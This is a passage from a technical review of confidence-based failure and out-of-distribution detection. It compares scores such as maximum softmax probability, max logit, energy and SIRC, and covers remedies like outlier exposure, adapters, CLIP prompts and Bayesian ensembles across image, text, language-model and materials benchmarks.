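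| Half-hidden dog, labelled "dog" | 1, 6, 0 | 0.991 | 6 |
| Dog, labelled "cat" | 7, 6.5, 0 | 0.622 | 7 |
| Fox | 2.5, 5, 0 | 0.918 | 5 |
| Airplane | 1.5, 1, 1 | 0.452 | 1.5 |

MSP ranks the mislabelled dog fourth, below the fox. Max logit ranks it second and leaves the other four pictures in the same order. The dog has strong features for two classes, so its two highest logits are nearly equal, which lowers its MSP but not its max logit.

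For new-class detection, the three known animals should score higher than the fox and the airplane, which gives six pairs to compare. Max logit orders all six pairs correctly, and MSP orders five correctly. For failure detection, the two correctly labelled pictures should score higher than the other three, which again gives six pairs. Here MSP orders all six correctly, and max logit orders five correctly. Each score therefore has an AUROC of 100% on one task and 83% on the other.

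Yang and colleagues found this pattern in real networks when they split the known photographs by whether the label was right. In each column below, the group named first should score higher.

| Score | Right label against new class | Wrong label against new class | Right label against wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Max logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

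Max logit is no better than MSP at separating new classes from correctly labelled photographs. Its whole advantage in new-class detection comes from giving higher scores to mislabelled photographs. For the same reason, it loses nearly 9 points when the task is to separate right labels from wrong ones.

These figures also explain the size of the loss. If the classifier mislabels about 23% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, new classes make up about 73% of the inputs to reject, and the mislabeled photographs make up the other 27%. Max logit's failure-detection AUROC should then be 0.73 × 86.3 + 0.27 × 77.7 = 84.0%, close to the measured 84.1%.

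MSP's lead over energy grows from 3.8 points on ordinary photographs to between 5 and 10 on altered ones. On sketches, MSP reaches 76.8%, compared with 46.4% in new-class detection. The sketches have the same MSP scores in both tests, but the target is different. A ResNet-50 mislabels about three quarters of the sketches, and low scores on those now count as successes.

### How hard is MSP to beat?

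In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from several research fields whose methods had rarely been tested against one another. They trained small convolutional networks and a pretrained vision transformer on six datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue images and house numbers. They tested the scores on ordinary images, corrupted images, new classes and unfamiliar varieties of known classes.

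They ranked methods by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all thresholds. Lower is better. With the five pictures above, MSP accepts the clear cat first, then the half-hidden dog, the fox, the mislabelled dog and the airplane. The error rate after each acceptance is 0, 0, 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, which averages 0.287. For max logit, the average is 0.387.

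Unlike AUROC, AURC also improves when a method makes the classifier more accurate, which matters for methods that change the training or the prediction. ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better failure-detection AUROC on both CIFAR datasets than MSP averaged over 50 predictions with randomly disabled units (dropout). But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and MSP with dropout had the better AURC on both datasets.

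The table gives AURC, multiplied by 1,000, for the transformer trained on CIFAR-100. For the unseen varieties, the network learned broad categories with one class missing from each.

| Score | Ordinary | Unseen varieties | Corrupted | New classes from CIFAR-10 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 14.2 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 238 | 456 |
| Max logit | 23.5 | 86.1 | 79.0 | 226 | 452 |
| Mahalanobis | 21.4 | 158 | 83.4 | 219 | 470 |

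MSP is the best score except on tests with new classes, where max logit has a small lead. Jaeger and colleagues removed mislabelled known pictures from those tests, so the lead can't come from ranking them higher. The lead isn't stable, since with the convolutional network MSP did better than max logit on the same CIFAR-10 classes (312 against 318, where lower is better).

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method they tested beats the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. They count both plain MSP and its dropout version as baselines, and report that at least one of them was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Counting both favors the baseline, because a user has to choose one in advance. On tissue images from a shifted source, the transformer's AURC was 62.5 with plain MSP and 304 with dropout. ConfidNet also halved plain MSP's AURC on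 ordinary tissue images with the convolutional network (5.04 against 10.1), although results on that dataset varied a lot between runs.

Some earlier comparisons may have underrated MSP because 32-bit arithmetic rounds very high scores to exactly 1. This happens, for example, when one logit leads its only rival by 18, which gives an MSP of about 0.999999985. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, switching from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's failure-detection AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%.

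Averly and Chao tested five scores on ImageNet classifiers, including ResNets of three depths, a vision transformer and CLIP. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. MSP then accepted the fewest misclassified photographs with every classifier. It was also generally the best at separating right from wrong labels on sketches, renditions and other altered pictures. No score was consistently best at rejecting new classes. MSP tended to fall behind on these with the more accurate classifiers but did best with a CLIP ResNet-50.

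The usual threshold accepts 95% of all known photographs, including those the classifier gets wrong. MSP gives those photographs low scores, so its threshold must be low to accept them. When Averly and Chao set the threshold using only correctly classified photographs, every score accepted fewer new-class pictures. MSP improved the most and matched the more advanced methods. Much of its apparent weakness on new classes therefore comes from requiring it to accept the classifier's mistakes.

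Across these studies, MSP is hard to beat at catching wrong predictions on known classes, for both convolutional networks and transformers. The studies don't show that it is the best detector of new classes.

Two recent papers still treat MSP as the baseline that other scores must outperform, though both are summarizing older results here. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites earlier work that found MSP to be the best score across many datasets and networks. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites careful evaluations in which elaborate alternatives rarely outperformed MSP and other simple scores. It also cites a medical benchmark in which no score was consistently best.

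Shin and Kim (2026) present a more serious challenge to MSP in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They point out that MSP hardly responds to small feature changes in directions that don't affect confidence, as with the fox's red coat in the earlier example. Their method, CANARY, recovers some of this information by measuring how typical the features are of a class. It matched or beat MSP on failure-detection AUROC in 379 of 385 tests across five networks, with the largest gains on natural shifts such as renditions. That count doesn't separate wins from ties or show how large the gains were. If other groups confirm the result, MSP will no longer be the best choice even for catching wrong labels.

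### Combining confidence with a second signal

The ideal score for failure detection is the probability that the label is right:

P(right label | x) = P(known class | x) × P(right label | x, known class)

MSP estimates only the last factor, because the classifier learned from known classes alone. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tries to add information about whether the class is known without losing MSP's ability to catch wrong labels. Xia and Bouganis had already found the reversal with energy on a ResNet-50. Energy detected unseen species better than MSP only because it gave mislabelled pictures of known species scores closer to those of correctly labelled ones.

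Their score, SIRC, is

C = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp(−b(S − a))),

where S is a second signal that tends to be lower for new classes. One choice for S is the sum of the features' absolute values, which is small when the features are weak. They set a to three standard deviations below the average S of known inputs, and b to one divided by that standard deviation. For most known inputs, the exponential is then close to zero and C ranks them almost as MSP does. When S is unusually low, the exponential grows and magnifies any doubt in MSP.

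| Invented input | MSP | S, in standard deviations from the known average | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known object, right label | 0.95 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Known object, wrong label | 0.62 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Far-OOD object | 0.95 | −5 | −0.42 |
| Near-OOD object | 0.95 | −1 | −0.06 |

SIRC separates the far object from the correctly labelled one even though their MSPs are equal, and it still gives the wrongly labelled one a low score. Simply adding S to MSP would make it harder to separate right labels from wrong ones, because S carries little information about which known class is correct.

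Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or outperformed MSP across a range of ImageNet-scale test sets and convolutional networks, while existing OOD detectors did not. SIRC's formula limits how much it can help in some cases. A near-OOD object with ordinary features still passes, and an input with an MSP of exactly 1 gets the highest possible score whatever S is. Xia and Bouganis also leave covariate-shifted inputs out of their task. A correctly labelled sketch with features as weak as the far object's would get the same low score.

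Even when the detector should reject both new-class inputs and inputs the classifier mislabels, the best score can depend on the mix. Xia and Bouganis found that the relative performance of methods changed with the share of new-class inputs, their source, and the penalty for accepting one compared with accepting a mislabeled input.

### Changing the classifier as well as the score

Zhu and Zhang's method, TrustLoRA, keeps MSP as the score and adjusts the network. It freezes the trained weights and learns small additions to them, called low-rank adapters. For a layer with weight matrix W, the adapter adds BA, the product of two narrow matrices. A stays at its random starting values, so training changes only B.

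Zhu and Zhang train one adapter with AugMix, which encourages the network to give the same prediction for a picture and two altered copies of it. They train another with outlier exposure, then add half of each adapter to the original weights. Changing these proportions requires no retraining and shifts the balance between catching wrong labels and catching new classes.

They tested it on corrupted pictures of known classes mixed with pictures of new classes, using 15 corruptions and six sets of new classes. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the mildest corruption. AURC is again multiplied by 1,000.

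| Training and score | Accuracy | AUROC, wrong labels | AUROC, new classes | AURC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 66.1% | 84.7% | 69.4% | 163.7 |
| AugMix adapter, MSP | 70.5% | 84.5% | 75.4% | 141.2 |
| AugMix adapter, energy | 70.5% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 158.4 |
| Outlier-exposure adapter, MSP | 64.0% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 147.4 |
| TrustLoRA, MSP | 70.3% | 84.0% | 83.5% | 129.6 |

The two AugMix rows show the same reversal on another dataset. With the same network, energy scores 0.2 points higher than MSP at rejecting new classes but almost 5 points lower at rejecting wrong labels.

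TrustLoRA reduces AURC by about a fifth compared with ordinary training. The gain comes from higher accuracy and much better detection of new classes, while its AUROC for detecting wrong labels is slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, all three measures improved and AURC fell by about half, from 56.0 to 28.7. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, AURC fell from 188.4 to 159.7, though that test used only one mild corruption, artificial frost.

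SIRC helped much less on the CIFAR-100 mixtures. It lowered AURC from 163.7 to 160.3 with ordinary training and from 141.2 to 139.9 with the AugMix adapter.

Zhu and Zhang argue that TrustLoRA's separate adapters work better than training the network on both goals at once, because one goal requires moving altered pictures of known classes towards their classes, while the other requires moving similar-looking pictures of new classes away. Their results support this only for the mildest corruption, where joint training of the full network had an AURC of 138.9 (lower is better). At the next level, joint training did better than TrustLoRA (142.7 against 149.1).

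## Do the same failures appear in text and other data?

A text classifier ends in the same kind of output layer as an image classifier, so MSP, max logit and energy work on it unchanged. A language model can also serve as a detector. It predicts each word from the words before it and so assigns a probability to any piece of text, and a low probability suggests that the text is unlike the training data.

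Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, compared the two. They split the content of a text into semantic features s, which depend on the label, and background features b, which don't. In a review, "beautifully" is evidence of a positive label, while "movie" or "book" is background. Their background shift is roughly a covariate shift. If s and b are independent, then

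p(y|x) ∝ p(s|y) p(b) p(y), and p(x) = p(s) p(b).

The background factor p(b) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the label probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose a review's wording makes "positive" nine times as likely as "negative". An ideal classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 whether the review is about a film or a novel. If novels are a hundred times rarer in the training text, p(x) is a hundred times lower for the novel review. A confidence-based detector should therefore miss a pure background shift, while a detector based on text likelihood should catch it.

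To test this, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models of similar size on the same training texts, RoBERTa as a classifier and GPT-2 as a language model. They scored each text by its perplexity under GPT-2. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the words, so three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4. Higher perplexity means less familiar text.

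The table gives AUROC for some of their pairs. The SNLI, MNLI and RTE datasets contain sentence pairs, and the classifier must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first.

| Training text | Unfamiliar text | What changed | MSP | Perplexity | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news categories | 36 other categories | Class | 78.9% | 60.2% | – |
| Four encyclopedia classes | Ten other classes | Class | 88.8% | 75.4% | – |
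| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Appearance | 57.5% | 98.7% | +0.6 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Appearance | 85.9% | 98.9% | −9.3 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Appearance | 75.6% | 96.7% | −12.2 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Appearance | 56.1% | 75.7% | −4.4 |
| MNLI | RTE | Mostly appearance | 76.5% | 68.0% | −8.3 |

MSP outperformed perplexity on both pairs with unseen classes, but perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve pairs with a covariate shift. The exception was MNLI against RTE, where the labels also differ slightly because RTE has two and MNLI has three.

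Real classifiers don't ignore the background completely. MSP tended to flag a new source more often when the classifier made more mistakes on it. Across the twelve pairs, the drop in accuracy and MSP's AUROC correlated at about 0.75. The CLIP models showed the same pattern on renditions and sketches.

Perplexity is not a general solution, because unfamiliar text can still be easy to predict. When "and true is true" was added five times to each MNLI premise, perplexity's AUROC was 19.6%, which means the altered pairs usually had lower perplexity than the originals. For pairs in which the second sentence nearly repeats the first but swaps in an antonym, the AUROC was 4.5%. MSP was close to chance on both (51.6% and 55.3%).

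### A new source with the same labels

Li and colleagues ran a similar test with BART, another pretrained network, fine-tuned on MNLI. MNLI draws on many genres, including fiction and transcribed conversation, while SNLI comes entirely from image captions. At the threshold that accepts 95% of MNLI, the four confidence scores accepted between 95.0% and 95.7% of SNLI, so they did not separate the two datasets.

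They count this as a failure, but SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI: entailment, neutral and contradiction. A detector should therefore accept every SNLI pair under the new-class rule and reject every pair under the any-shift rule. The RoBERTa network that Arora and colleagues trained on MNLI labelled 80.4% of SNLI correctly, so a perfect detector for that network would reject about a fifth of the pairs under the correctness rule.

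The second test set, QNLI, is a stronger example of failure. Each example pairs a question with a Wikipedia sentence, and the task is to decide whether the sentence contains the answer, so the three MNLI labels don't fit it well. The detectors still accept most of these pairs. The paper's text puts the acceptance rate above 92%, but its table gives 82.6% for MSP, 82.7% for entropy, 88.3% for energy and 88.4% for max logit.

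### Requests that resemble known ones

A banking assistant classifies each request by its intent, such as checking a balance or reporting fraud. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a customer asks for a banking service that is not among the intents the assistant was trained on. They held out 27 of 77 banking intents at random, using requests with those intents as near-OOD inputs and requests unrelated to banking as far-OOD inputs.

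With ten training examples per intent, a RoBERTa classifier using MSP caught 79.1% of the near requests and 94.0% of the far ones. It also accepted and correctly labelled fewer of the known requests in the near test (59.7%) than in the far test (70.3%). The real gap in detection is wider than 79.1% to 94.0%, because Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each test, while a deployed system would need one threshold for both.

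In another test, the network confused the unseen intent "bill due" with the known intent "bill balance". Shared words such as "bill" and "pay" could explain this, so Zhang and colleagues masked the five words the two intents shared most often. One masked request still contained "what day" and "water", but the network labelled it "bill balance" with an MSP of 0.84. After masking, the network still confused most of the same pairs of intents, so shared keywords explain at most part of the confusion.

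These are small networks trained on few examples, but newer papers describe the same difficulty. *DROID* (2025) calls MSP-style rules brittle and says unsupported requests are still difficult to detect. It still applies a threshold to the softmax output but changes the network that produces it. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which tries to keep a language model within permitted topics, also finds near-OOD detection much harder than far-OOD. It attributes this to intents sharing large parts of their activation patterns, which is feature overlap in text.

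### Language models that write their answers

A language model that summarises or translates also has a softmax output, with one class for each token (a word or part of a word). Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether the perplexity of a model's own output can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Output perplexity is based on the probability the model assigns to its answer, so it is the counterpart of MSP. The tests above used the perplexity of the input instead.

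They fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC news articles and tested it on five other sources. The last column gives the AUROC of relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures how much farther an output's internal representation is from those of the training summaries than from those of outputs for ordinary web pages.

| Source of the text | Group | Perplexity | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
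| CNN and Daily Mail news | Near | 42.4% | 95.8% |
| 38 news publications | Near | 66.5% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | Far | 90.9% | 99.8% |
| Forum discussions | Far | 80.0% | 99.3% |
| Casual dialogues | Far | 85.1% | 99.8% |

Perplexity was clearly worse on the near group and ranked most CNN and Daily Mail articles as more familiar than BBC ones. A common failure on CNN articles was the model's output of "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. In translation, perplexity did poorly on all nine test sets, with AUROC between 34% and 66%.

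The near group here contains other publishers' news, and a good summary of a CNN article is still useful. Ren and colleagues therefore also studied selective generation, in which the system shows only the outputs it predicts will be good. They asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 5 and measured how well each score agreed with the ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

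For BBC articles, τ was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for relative Mahalanobis distance. For casual dialogues, perplexity's τ fell to 0.068. When all four rated sources were mixed, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for the distance and 0.415 for the sum of their percentile ranks. Combining them helps because perplexity helps rank outputs for familiar inputs, while the distance helps spot unfamiliar inputs. SIRC similarly combines MSP with a second signal.

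The numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Ren and colleagues tested only models with separate networks for processing the input and generating the output. They expected their distance scores to work for models such as GPT-3, which use a single network for both, but did not test this.

### Falling back on a default answer

Classifiers tend to revert to the label frequencies of their training data on unfamiliar inputs, and language models have a related default. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a fine-tuned model falls back on the kind of answer it learned to give for fine-tuning questions it couldn't answer from its earlier training. For these questions, the model can still reduce its loss by learning the best single guess:

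P_unf = the distribution P(y) that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

They tested this with the language model Llama 2 7B. Before fine-tuning, they gave the model a few worked examples and counted a question as unfamiliar if the model still answered it badly. They then changed only the target answers for the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions.

One model was trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the letters A to D. For another, the training answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. On trivia questions, a model trained to answer unfamiliar examples with "I don't know" gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number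 of "I don't know" labels was assigned regardless of familiarity, the model's use of the reply did not depend on how familiar a question was.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards, also let the researchers choose whether the model guessed or abstained by default. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options averages 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing was better and the model increasingly guessed. When abstaining scored zero, the model increasingly abstained.

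These defaults affect what a confidence score can detect. The MSP is 0.25 for an even spread over four letters and 0.5 for an even split between B and C, and it could be near 1 if every unfamiliar example had the same target. Kang and colleagues produced such a case with reward models, which score answers written by other models. When all the unfamiliar training answers were correct, the reward model increasingly predicted "correct" for unfamiliar answers, including wrong ones.

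A fine-tuned language model differs from a fixed-class classifier in several ways. Kang and colleagues note that the fine-tuned model's default comes from its unfamiliar examples, not from all its training data. A cat-and-dog classifier also has no correct label for a fox, but a language model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly or write that it doesn't know. The task is therefore closer to failure detection than to new-class detection. A confident "I don't know" is a good response to an unfamiliar question, even though its token probabilities are high.

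Wording also affects a language model's confidence, because the model can split its probability among several phrasings of the same answer. Suppose it gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.25 to three phrasings of the correct answer. The most likely phrasing has a probability of only 0.4, although the answer's total probability is 0.95. A classifier doesn't have this problem, because each class has exactly one output.

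### Predicting the properties of materials

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested detectors on graph neural networks that predict a number, such as a crystal's stiffness or refractive index. These networks represent a material as atoms and the links between them. The benchmark combines five properties, four network designs and fifteen ways of splitting materials by composition or structure. One split separates carbides from everything else. The larger group supplies the training data and the smaller one counts as OOD. Dropping splits with too few materials left 264 settings.

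All fifteen unsupervised detectors had a median AUROC within 1 percentage point of chance. The best of them, which measures the angle between a material's features and those of its nearest training example, averaged 53.1%.

Yu and colleagues left confidence-based methods out of their benchmark of fifteen detectors, and a network that outputs a single number has no class logits or softmax probabilities. ViM normally combines features with logits, but they used only its feature part. The benchmark shows that several feature-based detectors from image research fail on these networks, but it doesn't test whether other measures of the network's uncertainty would do better.

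Part of the problem appears to be missing information. Yu and colleagues trained linear probes on labelled examples of both groups. The probes averaged about 60% for refractive index and shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape) but about 50% for bulk modulus (resistance to compression) and the other two properties. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict bulk modulus from broad signals such as density without keeping the details of composition. That is possible, but shear and bulk modulus are closely related measures of stiffness, so the difference in their results needs independent confirmation.

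MOOD counts a detector as failing if it can't separate the two groups of materials, even when the network predicts both equally well. The network's average error was higher on the OOD group in only 153 of the 264 settings. In the other 111, a user who wanted accurate predictions would have had little reason to reject the OOD group as a whole.

Where the error did rise, detection tended to improve. In the fitted trend for the best detector, AUROC was about 18 points higher when the error doubled, although the trend explained less than half of the variation. The detectors were also somewhat useful for avoiding bad predictions. On a scale where rejecting materials at random scores 0 and rejecting the worst predictions first scores 1, they scored between 0.14 and 0.37.

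## What reduces these failures, and at what cost?

A good remedy lowers the scores of unseen classes that resemble known ones without lowering the scores of known objects shown in a new style. Researchers have tested most remedies on these unseen classes, but far fewer on sketches, blurred photographs or other altered pictures of known classes.

### Larger networks and broader pretraining

A network trained on many kinds of picture is more likely to have learned a feature that distinguishes foxes from dogs. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) made an early case for this remedy in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the similar but unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues cite it among the work showing that size and pretraining reliably raise benchmark scores, then ask how far the gains extend to ImageNet. The table gives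 their FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar pictures accepted, for five networks.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, max logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, max logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| ViT-G/14, DINOv2 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

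With max logit, the gap between the two test sets shrinks from 26 points on the ResNet-50 to 10 on the ViT-G/14, so the largest network improved more on the harder set. Self-supervised training alone doesn't explain the improvement. With MSP, a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, accepted 80.4% of ImageNet-OOD, slightly more than the ordinary ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues repeated their linear-probe test on twelve networks. The probe's error on ImageNet-OOD fell very slowly with scale and was still above 5 points on ViT-G/14. The best of six real detectors always did worse than the probe, and irrelevant feature directions again accounted for much of the gap.

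Across 54 networks, the relationship between MSP's AUROC and accuracy was close to linear up to an accuracy of about 75%. Above that, networks with similar accuracy differed more in AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the ImageNet-OOD images that are supposed to be new.

The scaling study did not test detectors on altered pictures of known classes. The best evidence on those comes from Averly and Chao's CLIP models, the largest of which accepted 96% of renditions and labelled 88% of them correctly. Broad pretraining therefore looks like the most promising remedy for both failures, although these results and the table above come from different experiments. It is expensive, and it doesn't suit a user who wants a warning whenever the style changes.

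### Classes described in words

CLIP can classify pictures without training on the known classes. It turns the picture and a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dalmatian", into vectors and picks the class whose text is most similar to the picture. The MCM score is the largest value after applying softmax to these similarities, so it is the counterpart of MSP. Other methods add texts for things outside the class list, so that an unfamiliar picture can match one of them instead. An added text helps only if it fits the new object better than the known class names do.

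*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces two ImageNet tests for such methods. One of them, ImageNet-X, divides the thousand ImageNet classes into 500 known and 500 unseen, separating classes that share a parent in WordNet. Dalmatians, for example, are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unseen. Both halves come from the same collection, which largely removes differences in source. "Unseen" means missing from the list of class names, since CLIP's pretraining may well have included both breeds.

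ImageNet-FS-X adds renditions, corrupted pictures and new photographs of both the known and the unknown classes. The detector should accept a sketch of a dalmatian, which is a known class, and reject a sketch of a Great Pyrenees, which is not. OpenOOD's full-spectrum test adds altered pictures only for the known classes.

The table gives AUROC for five of the nine methods tested. The first column combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the second combines SSB-hard and NINCO.

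| Method | Usual far sets | Usual near sets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.5% | 63.7% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% | 69.8% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 69.4% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% | 75.1% |

NegLabel, which compares each picture with extra labels, ranked first of the nine methods on the usual far sets but second to last on ImageNet-X, behind plain MCM. NegPrompt, which learns its extra texts from 16 pictures per known class, did best on ImageNet-X. So results on far sets are a poor guide to which CLIP method will separate neighbouring classes.

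Every method lost between 3.7 and 7.3 points when altered pictures were added. MSP lost more, 15 points, in OpenOOD's full-spectrum test on near classes, but this difference doesn't show that CLIP is more robust, because when known and unseen classes both appear as sketches, a detector that gives every sketch a low score still ranks many pairs correctly. The combined AUROC also doesn't measure how often a photograph of a new breed scores higher than a sketch of a known one.

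The four methods trained on example pictures lost 5.9 points on average, compared with 5.3 for the five that need no examples. Noda and colleagues conclude that methods trained on examples lose more because the examples tie them to one style. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference is small and the method with the largest loss, CLIPN-A, needs no examples.

A third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses changes that occur in practice. All nine methods scored between 51% and 57% on satellite photographs, where the classes are land uses and the covariate shift is a difference in year. On wildlife camera photographs, NegLabel scored 78.7%, while NegPrompt, which scored highest on ImageNet-X, reached only 57.6%. The unseen group there includes frames with no animal, which may be easier to reject than photographs of another species.

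CLIP without examples correctly classified only 7.6% of the wildlife pictures from familiar camera sites. LoCoOp, another method that learns from examples, raised this to 45.4% but lowered the AUROC of the same detection score from 72.5% to 65.5%. CLIP's broad pretraining therefore helps much less with specialised images, and training on a few examples can improve classification without improving detection.

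### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure trains the network to be unsure about pictures of other classes by using a loss with two parts:

L = average of −log p(correct class) over known pictures + α × average of −(1/K) Σ log p(k) over outliers

The second part of the loss is lowest when the network gives all K classes equal probability. With ten classes, this part is then log 10, or about 2.30, for an outlier. If the network gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, it rises to 4.15.

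The gain on near classes can be large. In the CIFAR-10 results listed in *BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025), outlier exposure reached a near AUROC of 94.1% and a far AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 87.7% and 91.0% for MSP on an ordinary network. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by one point. The near sets include Tiny ImageNet. If the training outliers were TIN-597, OpenOOD's usual choice, the network was trained on pictures unusually similar to that test set, though of different classes.

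Li and colleagues used TIN-597 with an α of 0.5 in their CIFAR-10 experiment. Detection did not improve on handwritten digits, which do not look much like the outliers.

The drawback in that experiment was a loss of more than 10% in accuracy on covariate-shifted inputs. These were corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of the same kinds of object from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not how many of these pictures the detector would accept. A network trained to be unsure about unusual inputs could well reject more of them, but a separate test is needed to find out.

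This loss of accuracy can be avoided. On mildly corrupted CIFAR-100 images, TrustLoRA, which combines outlier exposure with training on altered images, was more accurate than ordinary training.

### A class for everything else

Another option is to add a "none of these" output to the classifier and train it on examples of that category. The system rejects a picture when this output gets a high probability. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural fix because the network learns the distinction the detector needs.

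One test used a ResNet-18 with two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and an extra class made up of cups and skyscrapers. When shown the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, the network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in the extra class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Li and colleagues measured closeness by comparing the class names with BERT, a language model, which is a rough guide to how similar the pictures look. The mouse in CIFAR-100 is the animal, but its name may be close to "keyboard" because a mouse is also a computer device. They also used only two outlier classes, so the experiment doesn't show how well a large and varied extra class would work. But it shows that the new class needs to resemble the outliers more than it resembles the known classes, and a near-OOD input by definition resembles a known class.

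The experiment included no altered pictures of keyboards or porcupines. If the extra class contained many drawings and the known classes only photographs, the network could learn to put drawings in the extra class, whatever they depict.

### Several networks instead of one

A single network gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each when a picture is ambiguous, and it may do the same for an unfamiliar animal. The amount of disagreement among several separately trained networks might distinguish these cases. Bayesian methods work on the same principle, averaging predictions over a range of plausible weights, called a posterior distribution, instead of using one set.

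The entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of each network + disagreement

The first part on the right is aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement is epistemic uncertainty. In this invented example, two networks each give probabilities for cat and dog.

| Picture | Network 1 | Network 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
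|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred dog | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fox | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

MSP can't separate the two pictures because their averaged predictions are the same, but the disagreement among the individual predictions can. Using that disagreement would address the confusion between label uncertainty and novelty.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement depends on the amount of training data. With more photographs of cats and dogs, the range of plausible weights narrows, so all plausible networks come to agree, even though foxes are as common as before. To test this, they took features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks. They used the Laplace approximation, which represents the posterior by a bell curve around the best weights. As the training set grew,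 the posterior narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the result of a single ordinary layer.

This shows that the method's advantage over a single network disappears with more data, but it doesn't show that the method becomes worse. The experiment also covered only the last layer, so the networks couldn't learn different features, as networks trained from different starting points can.

The theoretical argument also has an exception. Suppose the features include redness of coat, and every training animal scores exactly zero on it. No amount of such data can constrain the weight on redness, so a true Bayesian posterior leaves it uncertain, and plausible networks still give different predictions for the fox. If the training dogs range from grey to red, the data determine the weight and the predictions agree. The objection is therefore strongest when new classes differ from known ones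 in features that also vary among the known ones. An ordinary ensemble may not benefit from the exception, because the usual penalty on large weights can shrink an unused weight to zero in every network.

There is a better case for Bayesian methods on far inputs. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) made it in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, the source of the last-layer method that Li and colleagues used. With two classes, let m be the average difference between the logits and v its variance across plausible weights. A standard approximation gives

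p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8))).

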